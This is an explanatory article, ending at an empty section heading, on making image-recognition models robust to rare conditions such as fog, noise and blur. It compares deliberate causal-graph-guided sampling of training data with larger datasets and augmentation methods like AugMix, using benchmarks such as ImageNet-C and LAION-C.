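# Sampling training data to cover rare cases, as an alternative to larger datasets and augmentation

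## Rare conditions, corruption robustness and the proposal to sample data differently

A computer vision model learns to recognise what an image shows from a training set, usually a large collection of labelled photographs, most of them taken in ordinary conditions. A camera on a car records far more hours of clear daylight than of dense fog, and a model that reads street signs well in daylight may misread them in fog. Engineers can enlarge the dataset until it includes more fog, or add artificial fog to clear photographs, which is a form of augmentation (creating new training examples by altering existing ones). They can also change how the model trains, or choose the training data more deliberately, so that the rare conditions that matter are more common in the data than in the world.

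In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) found that models still lost much of their accuracy on degraded images. They judged that augmentation and ever-larger datasets were "likely not sustainable solutions" and asked for better ways of sampling training data. They based their argument on an account of how images arise.

### The causal graph behind an image

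The data-generating process is the real-world process, from scene to sensor to file, that produces the data and determines how often each condition occurs. Drenkow and colleagues describe it with a structural causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for computing each variable from its direct causes and a random term. The street-sign entries below illustrate the variables.

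| Variable | What it stands for | Street-sign example | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (T) | The question the model must answer | Which sign is this? | None |
| Appearance factors (E_A) | Weather, lighting and similar nuisances | Fog at dusk | T |
| Distractors (E_D) | Other objects in the scene | A branch in front of the sign | T, E_A |
| Concepts (C) | The things of interest | A stop sign | T, E_A |
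| Sensor (S) | Noise, lens, camera position | A camera at high sensitivity | C, E_D |
| Rendering (R) | Processing after capture | JPEG compression | S |
| Image (X) | The final file | The photograph | R |
| Label (Y) | The right answer | "Stop" | T, X |

Together, the rules give every combination of values a probability, which is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The graph is coarse. For example, weather affects the sensor only through the contents of the scene. Drenkow and colleagues offer the graph as a conceptual framework and expect specialists to refine it for a particular camera or field.

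Sorting conditions by cause separates images that look similar but have different origins. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, adopt the division into environment, sensor and rendering and add a stage for transmission and system faults. Their main example is blur, which can come from an out-of-focus lens, a moving camera or smoothing by the camera's software. Lens blur varies with an object's distance, motion blur varies with speed and exposure time, and software often blurs the whole frame evenly. A dataset with many examples of one kind of blur may therefore have almost none of another.

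These degradations are all corruptions. A corruption is a natural change to an input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody designed to fool the model. The term excludes adversarial examples, which an attacker computes for that purpose. A model's corruption robustness is the extent to which it keeps its performance on corrupted inputs.

Drenkow and colleagues then define the tail. A value $e$ of the appearance factors lies in the tail if

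$$p(E_A = e) < \delta$$

for some small threshold $\delta$, and the same goes for rare values of the other environmental, sensor and rendering variables. They do not fix $\delta$. The definition also needs some care with continuous quantities, since visibility of exactly 48.3 metres has probability zero on any day. One has to group values first ("visibility below 50 metres"), and the grouping partly decides what counts as rare. Combinations matter too. Fog may be fairly common and night very common while a half-hidden sign in fog at night is in the tail.

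### Making a rare condition common

To study a rare condition, researchers need more examples of it than occur naturally. A soft intervention describes this change formally by replacing the distribution of one variable, $p(E_A)$, with another, $p^*(E_A)$, and leaving the rest of the data-generating process unchanged. If fog covers one street-sign image in 1,000, a soft intervention might raise that to one in two without changing how signs are placed in scenes or how images are recorded and compressed. A hard intervention, written $do(E_A = \text{fog})$, would put fog in every image.

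Intervening on a condition can differ from selecting images that already have it. Noisy photographs come disproportionately from dark scenes, because cameras raise their sensitivity in the dark. Selecting noisy photographs from an archive therefore also brings in more night scenes, whereas adding noise to a random sample keeps the original mix of day and night. For a variable without causes of its own, oversampling rare values has the same effect as making them more frequent. Drenkow and colleagues accordingly interpret augmentation as a soft intervention on the training data. Selection from an archive is a soft intervention only for some variables, which can be identified from the graph.

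The street-sign case also shows how a rare condition differs from a distribution shift, which is a change in the process that generates the data. If engineers photographing signs in one region move their cameras to another country, the joint distribution shifts because the signs, languages and landscape change. Snow in Florida or Egypt is a rare condition because it is a low-probability draw from an unchanged process.

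In *RobustCLEVR*, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) later defined the distinctions in terms of the graph. A distribution shift is any change in the marginal or conditional distribution of a variable. An input is out-of-distribution if the process gives it zero probability, which is an extreme case of shift. A long-tail input is a rare draw from the process. An adversarial input comes from direct manipulation of the image.

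If snow is a rare draw, a large enough sample from Florida will contain some, but if the process never produces snow, more data from it won't help. Which case applies depends on how the analyst defines the process. Drenkow and colleagues recognise that if one assumes a process that yields only clean images, a test set of corrupted ones counts as a shift. The same snowy photograph can therefore be classed as either a rare draw or a shift.

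### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose that a condition affects one image in 10,000 and that the images in a dataset are independent draws. A dataset of 100,000 images should then contain about ten examples. A dataset of 10,000 should contain one on average, but it contains none with probability

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A condition with a small probability $p$ is absent from $n$ images with probability about $e^{-np}$. A 95% chance of at least one example therefore requires roughly $3/p$ images, or 30,000 here. One example does little for training, and a thousand would take ten million images. Even the ten examples in the dataset of 100,000 show at most ten different signs. Real datasets usually cover rare conditions less well than this calculation suggests, because images are seldom independent, and ten foggy frames from one drive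 add little more than a single frame would.

Failures on such a condition barely lower average accuracy. A model that gets every one of these images wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point. A test set of 50,000 images would contain about five of them, too few to show whether errors reflect a weakness in the model or chance. Drenkow and colleagues point out that developers usually measure expected loss over the observed data, and that a model can do well by this measure without handling rare but important conditions.

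Combinations of rare conditions are rarer still. If three independent conditions each affect one image in 100, all three occur together in one image per million, so a dataset of a million images has a 37% chance of containing no such image. Twenty such conditions form 1,140 possible triples, and about one image in 1,000 shows at least three of the twenty conditions. About 18% of images show at least one. A deployed system will therefore receive unusual images regularly, though it may never receive the same unusual combination twice.

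Assuming that image distortions occur independently can mislead badly. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using the "exposure triangle" of photography. In low light, a camera can lengthen the exposure, which blurs moving objects; raise the sensitivity, which adds noise; or open the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus. It often does some of each, so all three distortions occur together.

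Suppose, as an invented example, that one image in 100 is taken in low light, and that each of the three distortions occurs in 90% of those images, independently of the others, and never elsewhere. All three then occur together in 0.73% of images. Multiplying their separate frequencies of 0.9% would give less than one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. Other combinations are rarer than the product suggests, because the causes of one condition rule out another. Working out which combinations a dataset is probably missing therefore requires some model of the causes, which is perhaps the best practical argument for the graph.

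### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Since natural examples are so scarce, most researchers manufacture them for testing. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They wrote algorithms for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

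- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a model trained on them will appear more robust than it is.

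They define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $D$ the distribution of clean images $x$ with labels $y$, and the weight on each corruption $c$ approximates its frequency in the real world. The score they compute is simpler. For each corruption type, they add up the classifier's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

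$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The 2021 review prints a different formula, which calculates a separate ratio for each severity and adds up all the ratios without averaging. That formula would make AlexNet's score 75 times too high and give more weight to mild severities, where AlexNet's error, the denominator, is smaller.

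ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7. This score is relative to AlexNet's error, so it is easier to interpret when converted back to an error rate. AlexNet gets 81.9% of foggy images wrong on average over the five severities, and ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is 66, meaning 66% of AlexNet's error, so ResNet-50 gets about 54% of them wrong. The same calculation gives about 71% for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's error averages about 61% across all 15 corruption types, compared with 23.9% on clean images, a loss of 37 percentage points of accuracy.

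AlexNet loses about 35 points, from a much lower starting accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this drop with a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that several years of better architectures had raised accuracy overall but had hardly changed how much accuracy networks lose to corruption. Some larger networks did better, such as ResNeXt-101, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

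Error rates on ImageNet-C have fallen a long way since. *DINOv2* (2023) lists errors of 61.4, 56.6 and 54.4 for three models that learned image features without labels. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models' results on the benchmark were levelling off. Li and colleagues also point out that web-scale collections already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, and a search of one such collection easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. For models trained on such collections, most of the 15 corruption types are no longer out-of-distribution, so a good score may reflect exposure to the test conditions as much as an ability to cope with new ones.

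Current models also fail unevenly across types of corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models that answer questions about images, using 133 corrupted versions of each test. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that depends heavily on the picture, about 65% to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by one point or less, depending on the model. Each model's worst corruption lowered its accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Visual severity predicted these losses poorly. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

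The severity scales are part of the problem. Becker and colleagues measured the distortion at each ImageNet-C level with standard image-quality metrics and found that the steps between levels are uneven within single corruption types, and that the same level can represent quite different amounts of distortion in different types. A team that chose what data to collect by how bad the images look to a person would therefore collect a lot of the wrong data.

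The score also gives every corruption type the same weight, although the definition it is based on calls for real-world frequencies. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions differ widely in both frequency and consequences. Drenkow and Unberath add that the benchmark treats corruptions as unrelated and divides continuous severities into steps. Equal weights prevent rare conditions from having little effect on the average, but a manufacturer cannot use an mCE to estimate how often its cameras will fail in Florida.

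### The 2021 review and what it asked for

Drenkow and colleagues searched the engineering database Compendex for work published between January 2012 and July 2021 and kept 53 studies that measured robustness to natural corruptions or tried to improve it. Robustness was the explicit aim of 31 studies, of which 13 relied mainly on data augmentation, 10 on network architecture and 8 on the training objective. Far more studies looked specifically at sensor corruptions such as noise and blur (25) than at environmental conditions such as rain and lighting (9).

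Most methods improved accuracy on corrupted data, often by more than 10 points over a baseline, but in most cases it remained more than 20 points below clean accuracy. Adversarial noise training, in which the training procedure searches for the noise that hurts the model most, is typical. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11.2 points to 50.4%, compared with 76.1% on clean images. For noise, 11 studies reported losses above 20 points even after applying their remedy, and six of those reported losses above 30.

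A gap of zero is probably out of reach on these tests, because people also fail to recognize some of the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". The studies used different datasets and severities, and the review has no common human baseline for estimating how much of the 20 points a better model could recover.

In their review, Drenkow and colleagues argue against relying on larger datasets for robustness. They accept, citing work by Robert Geirhos and others, that larger datasets were the most successful route to robustness at the time. But they observe that a measurable gap remained even with hundreds of millions of images, and they doubt that datasets can keep growing fast enough to close it. They argue that even if a fairly small number of variables described the data-generating process, covering it would take a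 prohibitive number of examples.

They have two objections to augmentation. First, several studies have found that training on one kind of corruption protects a model against that kind and little else, so engineers would have to anticipate a combinatorial explosion of conditions. Second, altered images are not guaranteed to resemble the rare cases that the process really produces. They expect most changes to the training objective to have the same limits, because many of these also work by manipulating the input images.

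The strength of the argument from combinations depends on how models generalise. If a model needs examples of every combination, the twenty conditions in the earlier calculation require examples of 1,140 triples, and even a very large dataset will contain very few examples of most of them. But twenty sets of examples might be enough if a model that has learned to handle fog and darkness separately can also handle fog in the dark. The studies in the review test whether training on one corruption helps with another that is absent from the training set. Failure to generalise in this way counts against augmentation with a short list of corruptions, but it doesn't show whether models can combine conditions they have learned separately. The review's pessimism about scale is justified only if they do this poorly.

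Drenkow and colleagues make the proposal in a single paragraph at the end of their review. They ask researchers to "develop methods for more intelligently sampling training data", using the causal graph to guide what they sample. They also ask for sufficient conditions for datasets, meaning a statement of what a training set must contain for a model to learn its concepts and withstand the corruptions it is likely to encounter. Finally, they ask for ways to predict a model's robustness from its training set, which would let a team find gaps in its data before training.

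They give no procedure for the sampling, though the graph suggests an outline. A team would list the conditions for each variable and estimate their frequencies from metadata such as time of day, location and sensor calibration. It would then choose a new distribution $p^*$ with more of the rare conditions and collect or select images to match. Choosing $p^*$ is the difficult step, since rare conditions range from harmless to ruinous.

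The later audit method by Drenkow and colleagues could inform that choice. It estimates the average causal effect of an imaging factor $V$ on a performance measure $M$,

$$ACE = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = \tilde{v})] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V = v)],$$

which is the expected change in, say, accuracy if every image had a long exposure $\tilde{v}$ in place of a normal one $v$. When the graph permits, analysts can estimate this from ordinary photographs with known camera settings and need not stage the conditions. Factors with large effects would be natural candidates for extra sampling. The method still needs enough photographs taken under the rare setting to support an estimate, so it suits uncommon conditions better than very rare ones.

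The proposal is hard to reconcile with the review's advice on testing. Drenkow and colleagues recommend that models not be exposed to the tail before the final evaluation, and they say that oversampling it during training induces "a false distribution shift". Graph-guided sampling would oversample the tail in this way. The two positions are compatible only if a team oversamples some rare conditions for training and keeps others back for the test. The test would then show whether the sampled data helps with conditions left out of training. This is harder to demonstrate than improvement on the sampled conditions, but more useful, because any plan will miss many combinations.

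Drenkow and colleagues proposed a research programme but did not test any sampling method. They catalogued augmentation, architecture and optimisation tactics, so the 53 studies offer no direct evidence on whether a better-chosen dataset would have narrowed the gap. Their follow-up work was mainly on evaluation, although Drenkow and Unberath also added rare corruptions to a training set and found that this did not guarantee robustness.

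## The case for larger and more varied datasets

Advocates of larger datasets argue that training depends on the number of foggy images, not on their share, which they accept will always be small. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs. A condition that affects one image in 10,000 would appear about 40,000 times in a collection of that size, and a million times in ten billion images. A combination that occurs once in a million images would still appear 10,000 times in the larger collection. Blur, noise and compression are hardly rare on the web. The calculation assumes that a condition is as common on the web as in the images the model will be used on.

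### More data from the same source

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, varied only the number of distinct examples used to train a given model. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web with very little filtering, then drew random subsets of ten billion and one billion, so all three datasets have the same mix. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, counting repeats, with one pass through the largest dataset, ten through the middle one and a hundred through the smallest.

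Increasing the dataset from ten billion to 100 billion training examples made no significant difference on familiar benchmarks. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. Results improved more on rarer material. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, the model had to identify where a picture came from after ten labelled examples per place. Its error fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Results also improved in languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web.

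Wang and colleagues fitted the errors to a power law,

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the amount of training and $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain after unlimited training on the same dataset. For Dollar Street, they estimated $\varepsilon$ at 56.4% with ten billion distinct examples. The model with 100 billion had already done better than that, so on this estimate no amount of repetition would have made up for the missing examples.

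At Telugu's share of the web, ten billion pairs could include up to four million in Telugu, and adding more pairs still helped. This supports using a larger dataset where another 90 billion pairs can be obtained, and it casts some doubt on the claim that several thousand examples of a rare condition are enough. However, the tasks concerned places and languages, and fog or sensor noise may behave differently.

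### What a single rare example is worth

A theoretical argument for keeping even one-off examples comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and setting. Many subgroups are so small that a dataset of $n$ images contains one example of them or none. If a learning algorithm cannot label a subgroup correctly without an example, it has to memorise the label of the one it has. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model trained on the whole dataset labels example $i$ correctly, and $p_{-i}$ the chance that it does so after training on everything except that example. Feldman measures memorisation by the difference,

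$$m_i = p_i - p_{-i}.$$

Memorising an example is useless if nothing like it ever recurs. It pays if the subgroup's frequency is around $1/n$, because other members will then turn up in the test data often enough to matter. A single example does not reveal which kind of subgroup it belongs to, so the algorithm does best by memorising both kinds. Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost of failing to do so:

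$$\text{error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples not fitted}].$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that the dataset contains exactly one example of it. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so an algorithm that guesses on all these examples adds about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9 \approx 0.07$ to its error. These seven percentage points are a large increase compared with the lowest achievable error in this case, which is about 15%.

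As the dataset grows, $1/n$ shrinks, and single examples from increasingly rare subgroups become useful. The theory is also a reason to keep odd-looking images, since useful ones can be indistinguishable from useless ones.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on ImageNet by training 2,000 models on random subsets of the data. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy rose substantially when a particular training image was included. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had this effect.

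The benefit depends on how much one example helps with others. In most of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang inspected, the training and test images were visibly alike. An image of a stop sign in fog may therefore help with similar images but not with a speed limit sign in fog, in which case a dataset needs both. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations. If this holds widely, the number of possible combinations is a weaker objection to larger datasets than it first appears. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

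### Effective robustness and the source of CLIP's gains

Models that do better on a standard test usually do better on a shifted one too. A higher score on the shifted test may therefore reflect better recognition in general, with no special ability to cope with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two:

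$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the shifted accuracy that one would predict from the standard accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ from 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet.

Ordinary models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, a fresh test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet, than on ImageNet itself. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet is therefore predicted to get about 63% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about six points, so a CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet would get about 69%. Its effective robustness $\rho$, the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the prediction, would be about six points. A positive $\rho$ does not by itself make a change worthwhile, because $\rho$ can rise while accuracy on both tests falls.

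Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts. The gains on photographs were small. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, and one trained on Google's 300 million labelled images had −0.23. When the researchers shrank ImageNet by factors of 2 to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

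That last result is compatible with the gains from 100 billion pairs because the two experiments measured different things. More data from the same source can raise accuracy on rare cases without raising it above the level that standard accuracy predicts. That gain would still be useful to a car manufacturer, but dataset size doesn't explain CLIP's unusual robustness.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, training on captions, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to place matching items close together and others far apart. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one set of models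 on the captions and another on ordinary class labels for the same images. Both sets showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy on shifted ones, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's models.

Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP was robust. Trained on about 15 million Flickr images with their captions, CLIP scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. A model that learned from the images alone, and was then trained on class names found in about a ninth of the captions, scored 35.7% and 18.8%, so its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts and training contrastively on ImageNet both made little difference. Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier subsampling experiments to rule out dataset size, and concluded that the training distribution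 explained almost all of CLIP's robustness.

The finding supports variety much more than size. Later, *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also found that changing the source of the training data can change effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP's effective robustness to drawings and artistic renditions depends on which images remain in its training set. However, no source is best for everything. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared models trained on two web collections and found that the better one depended on the visual factor, such as an object's shape or pattern.

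Some of the evidence for larger and more varied datasets depends on which test is used as the baseline. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that ImageNet accuracy is a natural baseline only for models trained on ImageNet. Models trained on Flickr images appear more robust than ImageNet models when the baseline is an ImageNet test, but the ranking reverses when it is a Flickr test. This undermines claims that one dataset produces more robust models than another. It affects the comparison between captions and class labels much less, because those models learned from the same images.

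These studies also used unmodified photographs, drawings and artworks. Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. CLIP's example therefore provides little evidence about robustness to noise or blur, which needs to be tested on corrupted images.

### LAION-C

Web training data already contains most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test web-trained models on unfamiliar ones. They compared each benchmark with web images using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two image collections and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from LAION, a large public web collection, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The measure depends on the network that extracts the features, in this case a CLIP model, but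 models also performed much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

The benchmark has six distortions that should be scarce even on the web:

- Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate.
- Vertical lines: short strokes of colour replace the original detail.
- Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the scene.
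- Stickers: patches from other photographs cover it.
- Luminance checkerboard: the brightness changes from square to square.

Each comes at five intensities. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and tools, which produced 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

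The best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average person. People did slightly better than the best model on Mosaic (58.0% against 53.6%) and about as well on Glitched. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model reached 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for geometric shapes and stickers, so the overall averages are less reliable than the results for the other four distortions.

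These scores are evidence against the view that web-trained models can handle only the corruptions in their training data. They do not show that the models recognize distorted objects the way people do. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the remaining background. People and models also tend to make mistakes on different images. Background clues are adequate for identifying a boat on water, but a car that relies on the type of road to identify a sign will sometimes be wrong.

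To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The model had originally learned from two billion web images. The comparison favors fine-tuning, which used the exact distortions in the test, but it shows how much a model can fail to learn from a huge general dataset.

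The results also give little support to dataset size as the main cause. The top model, from the EVA family, was pretrained on 30 million images and beat models pretrained on two billion, though its training targets came from a CLIP model and so drew indirectly on a larger collection. A mid-sized vision transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images scored 47.1%, while one trained on two billion web images scored 36.4%, possibly because it divides images into coarser patches. The best models are also hard to compare with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which scores 19.9%, because they differ from it in data, model size, architecture and training method.

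### Current models on corrupted images

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared recent image models on ImageNet-C by freezing each one and training a simple classifier on its features. The sizes of the two DINO datasets come from *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026).

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
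|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | About 1.7 billion selected images | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 86 billion image-text samples | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million selected images | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | More than 40 billion image-text pairs | 89.1% | 30.0 |

All four scored far higher than the ResNet-50 tested on the original benchmark, but models trained on more data did not always score higher. DINOv2 did better than SigLIP 2 with a tiny fraction of the images, and a version of CLIP with 18 billion parameters scored only 33.0. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 after training on about twelve times as much data, but it is also a much larger model and was trained differently.

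Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, now handle many of the classic image corruptions well. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Noise had a negligible effect and low contrast reduced scores by four to seven points on a quality scale, but rotating the figure reduced them by 19.4 points on average. Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models, which often handled severe noise and compression. Turning a picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity.

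This is roughly what one would expect if exposure were responsible, since noisy and compressed pictures are common online and upside-down ones are not. Architecture could also explain it. Saxena and colleagues found that robustness did not consistently rise with parameter count and that each model family had its own weaknesses. The smallest and largest Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on 3.8% of the corrupted tests. For InternVL models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, the figures were 9.8% and 9.0%. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

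The published rankings compare finished models, so they cannot show how much of DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 came from its extra images. Separating the causes would take an experiment like the one on 100 billion pairs, with the model and amount of training held fixed while the number of images varies, and with tests on fog, blur and noise. A second set of models could be trained on equal numbers of images that differ only in how many kinds of scene and weather they show.

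## The case for augmentation and synthetic examples

A team may have to collect millions of images to get a thousand that show a rare condition such as fog. Advocates of augmentation would instead add artificial fog to a thousand clear photographs. Nobody has to label the new images, because adding fog to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't change its label. The team can also choose how dense the fog is and add it to signs that nobody has yet photographed in fog.

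Some advocates go further and argue that a model trained on varied enough distortions may learn to ignore distortion in general. Engineers would then not need to list every combination of conditions in advance, a requirement that was one of the main objections in the 2021 review.

### Adding fog to a clear road

Drenkow and colleagues treat augmentation as a soft intervention, but how well an edit fits that description depends on where the condition occurs in the causal graph. JPEG compression is one of the last steps before the final file, so compressing a clean photograph reproduces the real effect almost exactly. Artificial sensor noise is less faithful, because real noise often comes with dark scenes and long exposures. Fog comes near the beginning of the graph and affects most of what follows.

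A common model of fog computes the colour of each pixel $x$ as

$$I(x) = J(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\right),$$

where $J(x)$ is the pixel's colour in clear air, $d(x)$ the distance to the object it shows, $A$ the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. If visibility is 50 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.06 per metre. A stop sign 25 metres away then keeps about 22% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 5%. The software therefore needs a distance for every pixel. Without one, it would fade a nearby sign and a distant car equally.

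The label "stop" is still correct for the sign at 25 metres. At 75 metres the sign has about 1% of its contrast left, and the label may describe something nobody could see in the image. If the model has to choose a safe speed instead, the right answer for a clear road may be wrong for a foggy one.

Adding fog to a finished photograph leaves the rest of the scene as it was in clear weather. In real fog, drivers turn on their headlights, which produce haloes, and slow down, which changes the spacing of the traffic. The camera's exposure may change, and droplets may collect on its lens. A true soft intervention on the weather would also affect the other cars and the sensor, whereas editing the photograph is closer to an intervention on rendering.

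These omissions may matter little to a model that only reads faded signs. But a model that locates other cars by their lights would learn from scenes where the lights are off. Only tests on photographs of real fog can show how much this reduces accuracy.

### AugMix

AugMix does not imitate fog or any other particular condition. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted to protect models against corruptions that their developers had not foreseen, because networks tend to memorise a fixed distortion used in training. For each training image $x$, the method works as follows:

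1. It draws three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of shades.
2. It applies each chain to a separate copy of the image and averages the copies pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one.
3. It blends this average with the original in a random proportion $m$.
4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second altered version, then penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and the two versions.

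The blended image is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short chains and adding back some of the original image produces a wide variety of images that stay close to it.

If $p$ is the model's prediction for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ its predictions for the altered versions, and $y$ the label, the training loss is

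$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which uses only the original image. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are, on average, from their mean. If a model choosing between "stop" and "yield" gives "stop" a probability of 90% for the original and 60% and 30% for the altered versions, the divergence is about 0.14. It would be zero if the three predictions were identical, even if they were wrong, so the model has to learn the correct answer from the first term.

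Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, and used no noise or blur. AugMix still lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Corruption error fell for all 15 corruption types, including by 21 points for contrast and 8 for fog. The drop for fog means that the model misclassified about 55% of foggy images instead of 61%.

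Most of the benefit came from the variety of the random chains. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark of small images, ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, gave 11.2%.

AugMix relies on operations that leave the content of an image roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that not every edit does this, and give the example of a colour change that makes one kind of bird look like another.

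### Searching for harder edits

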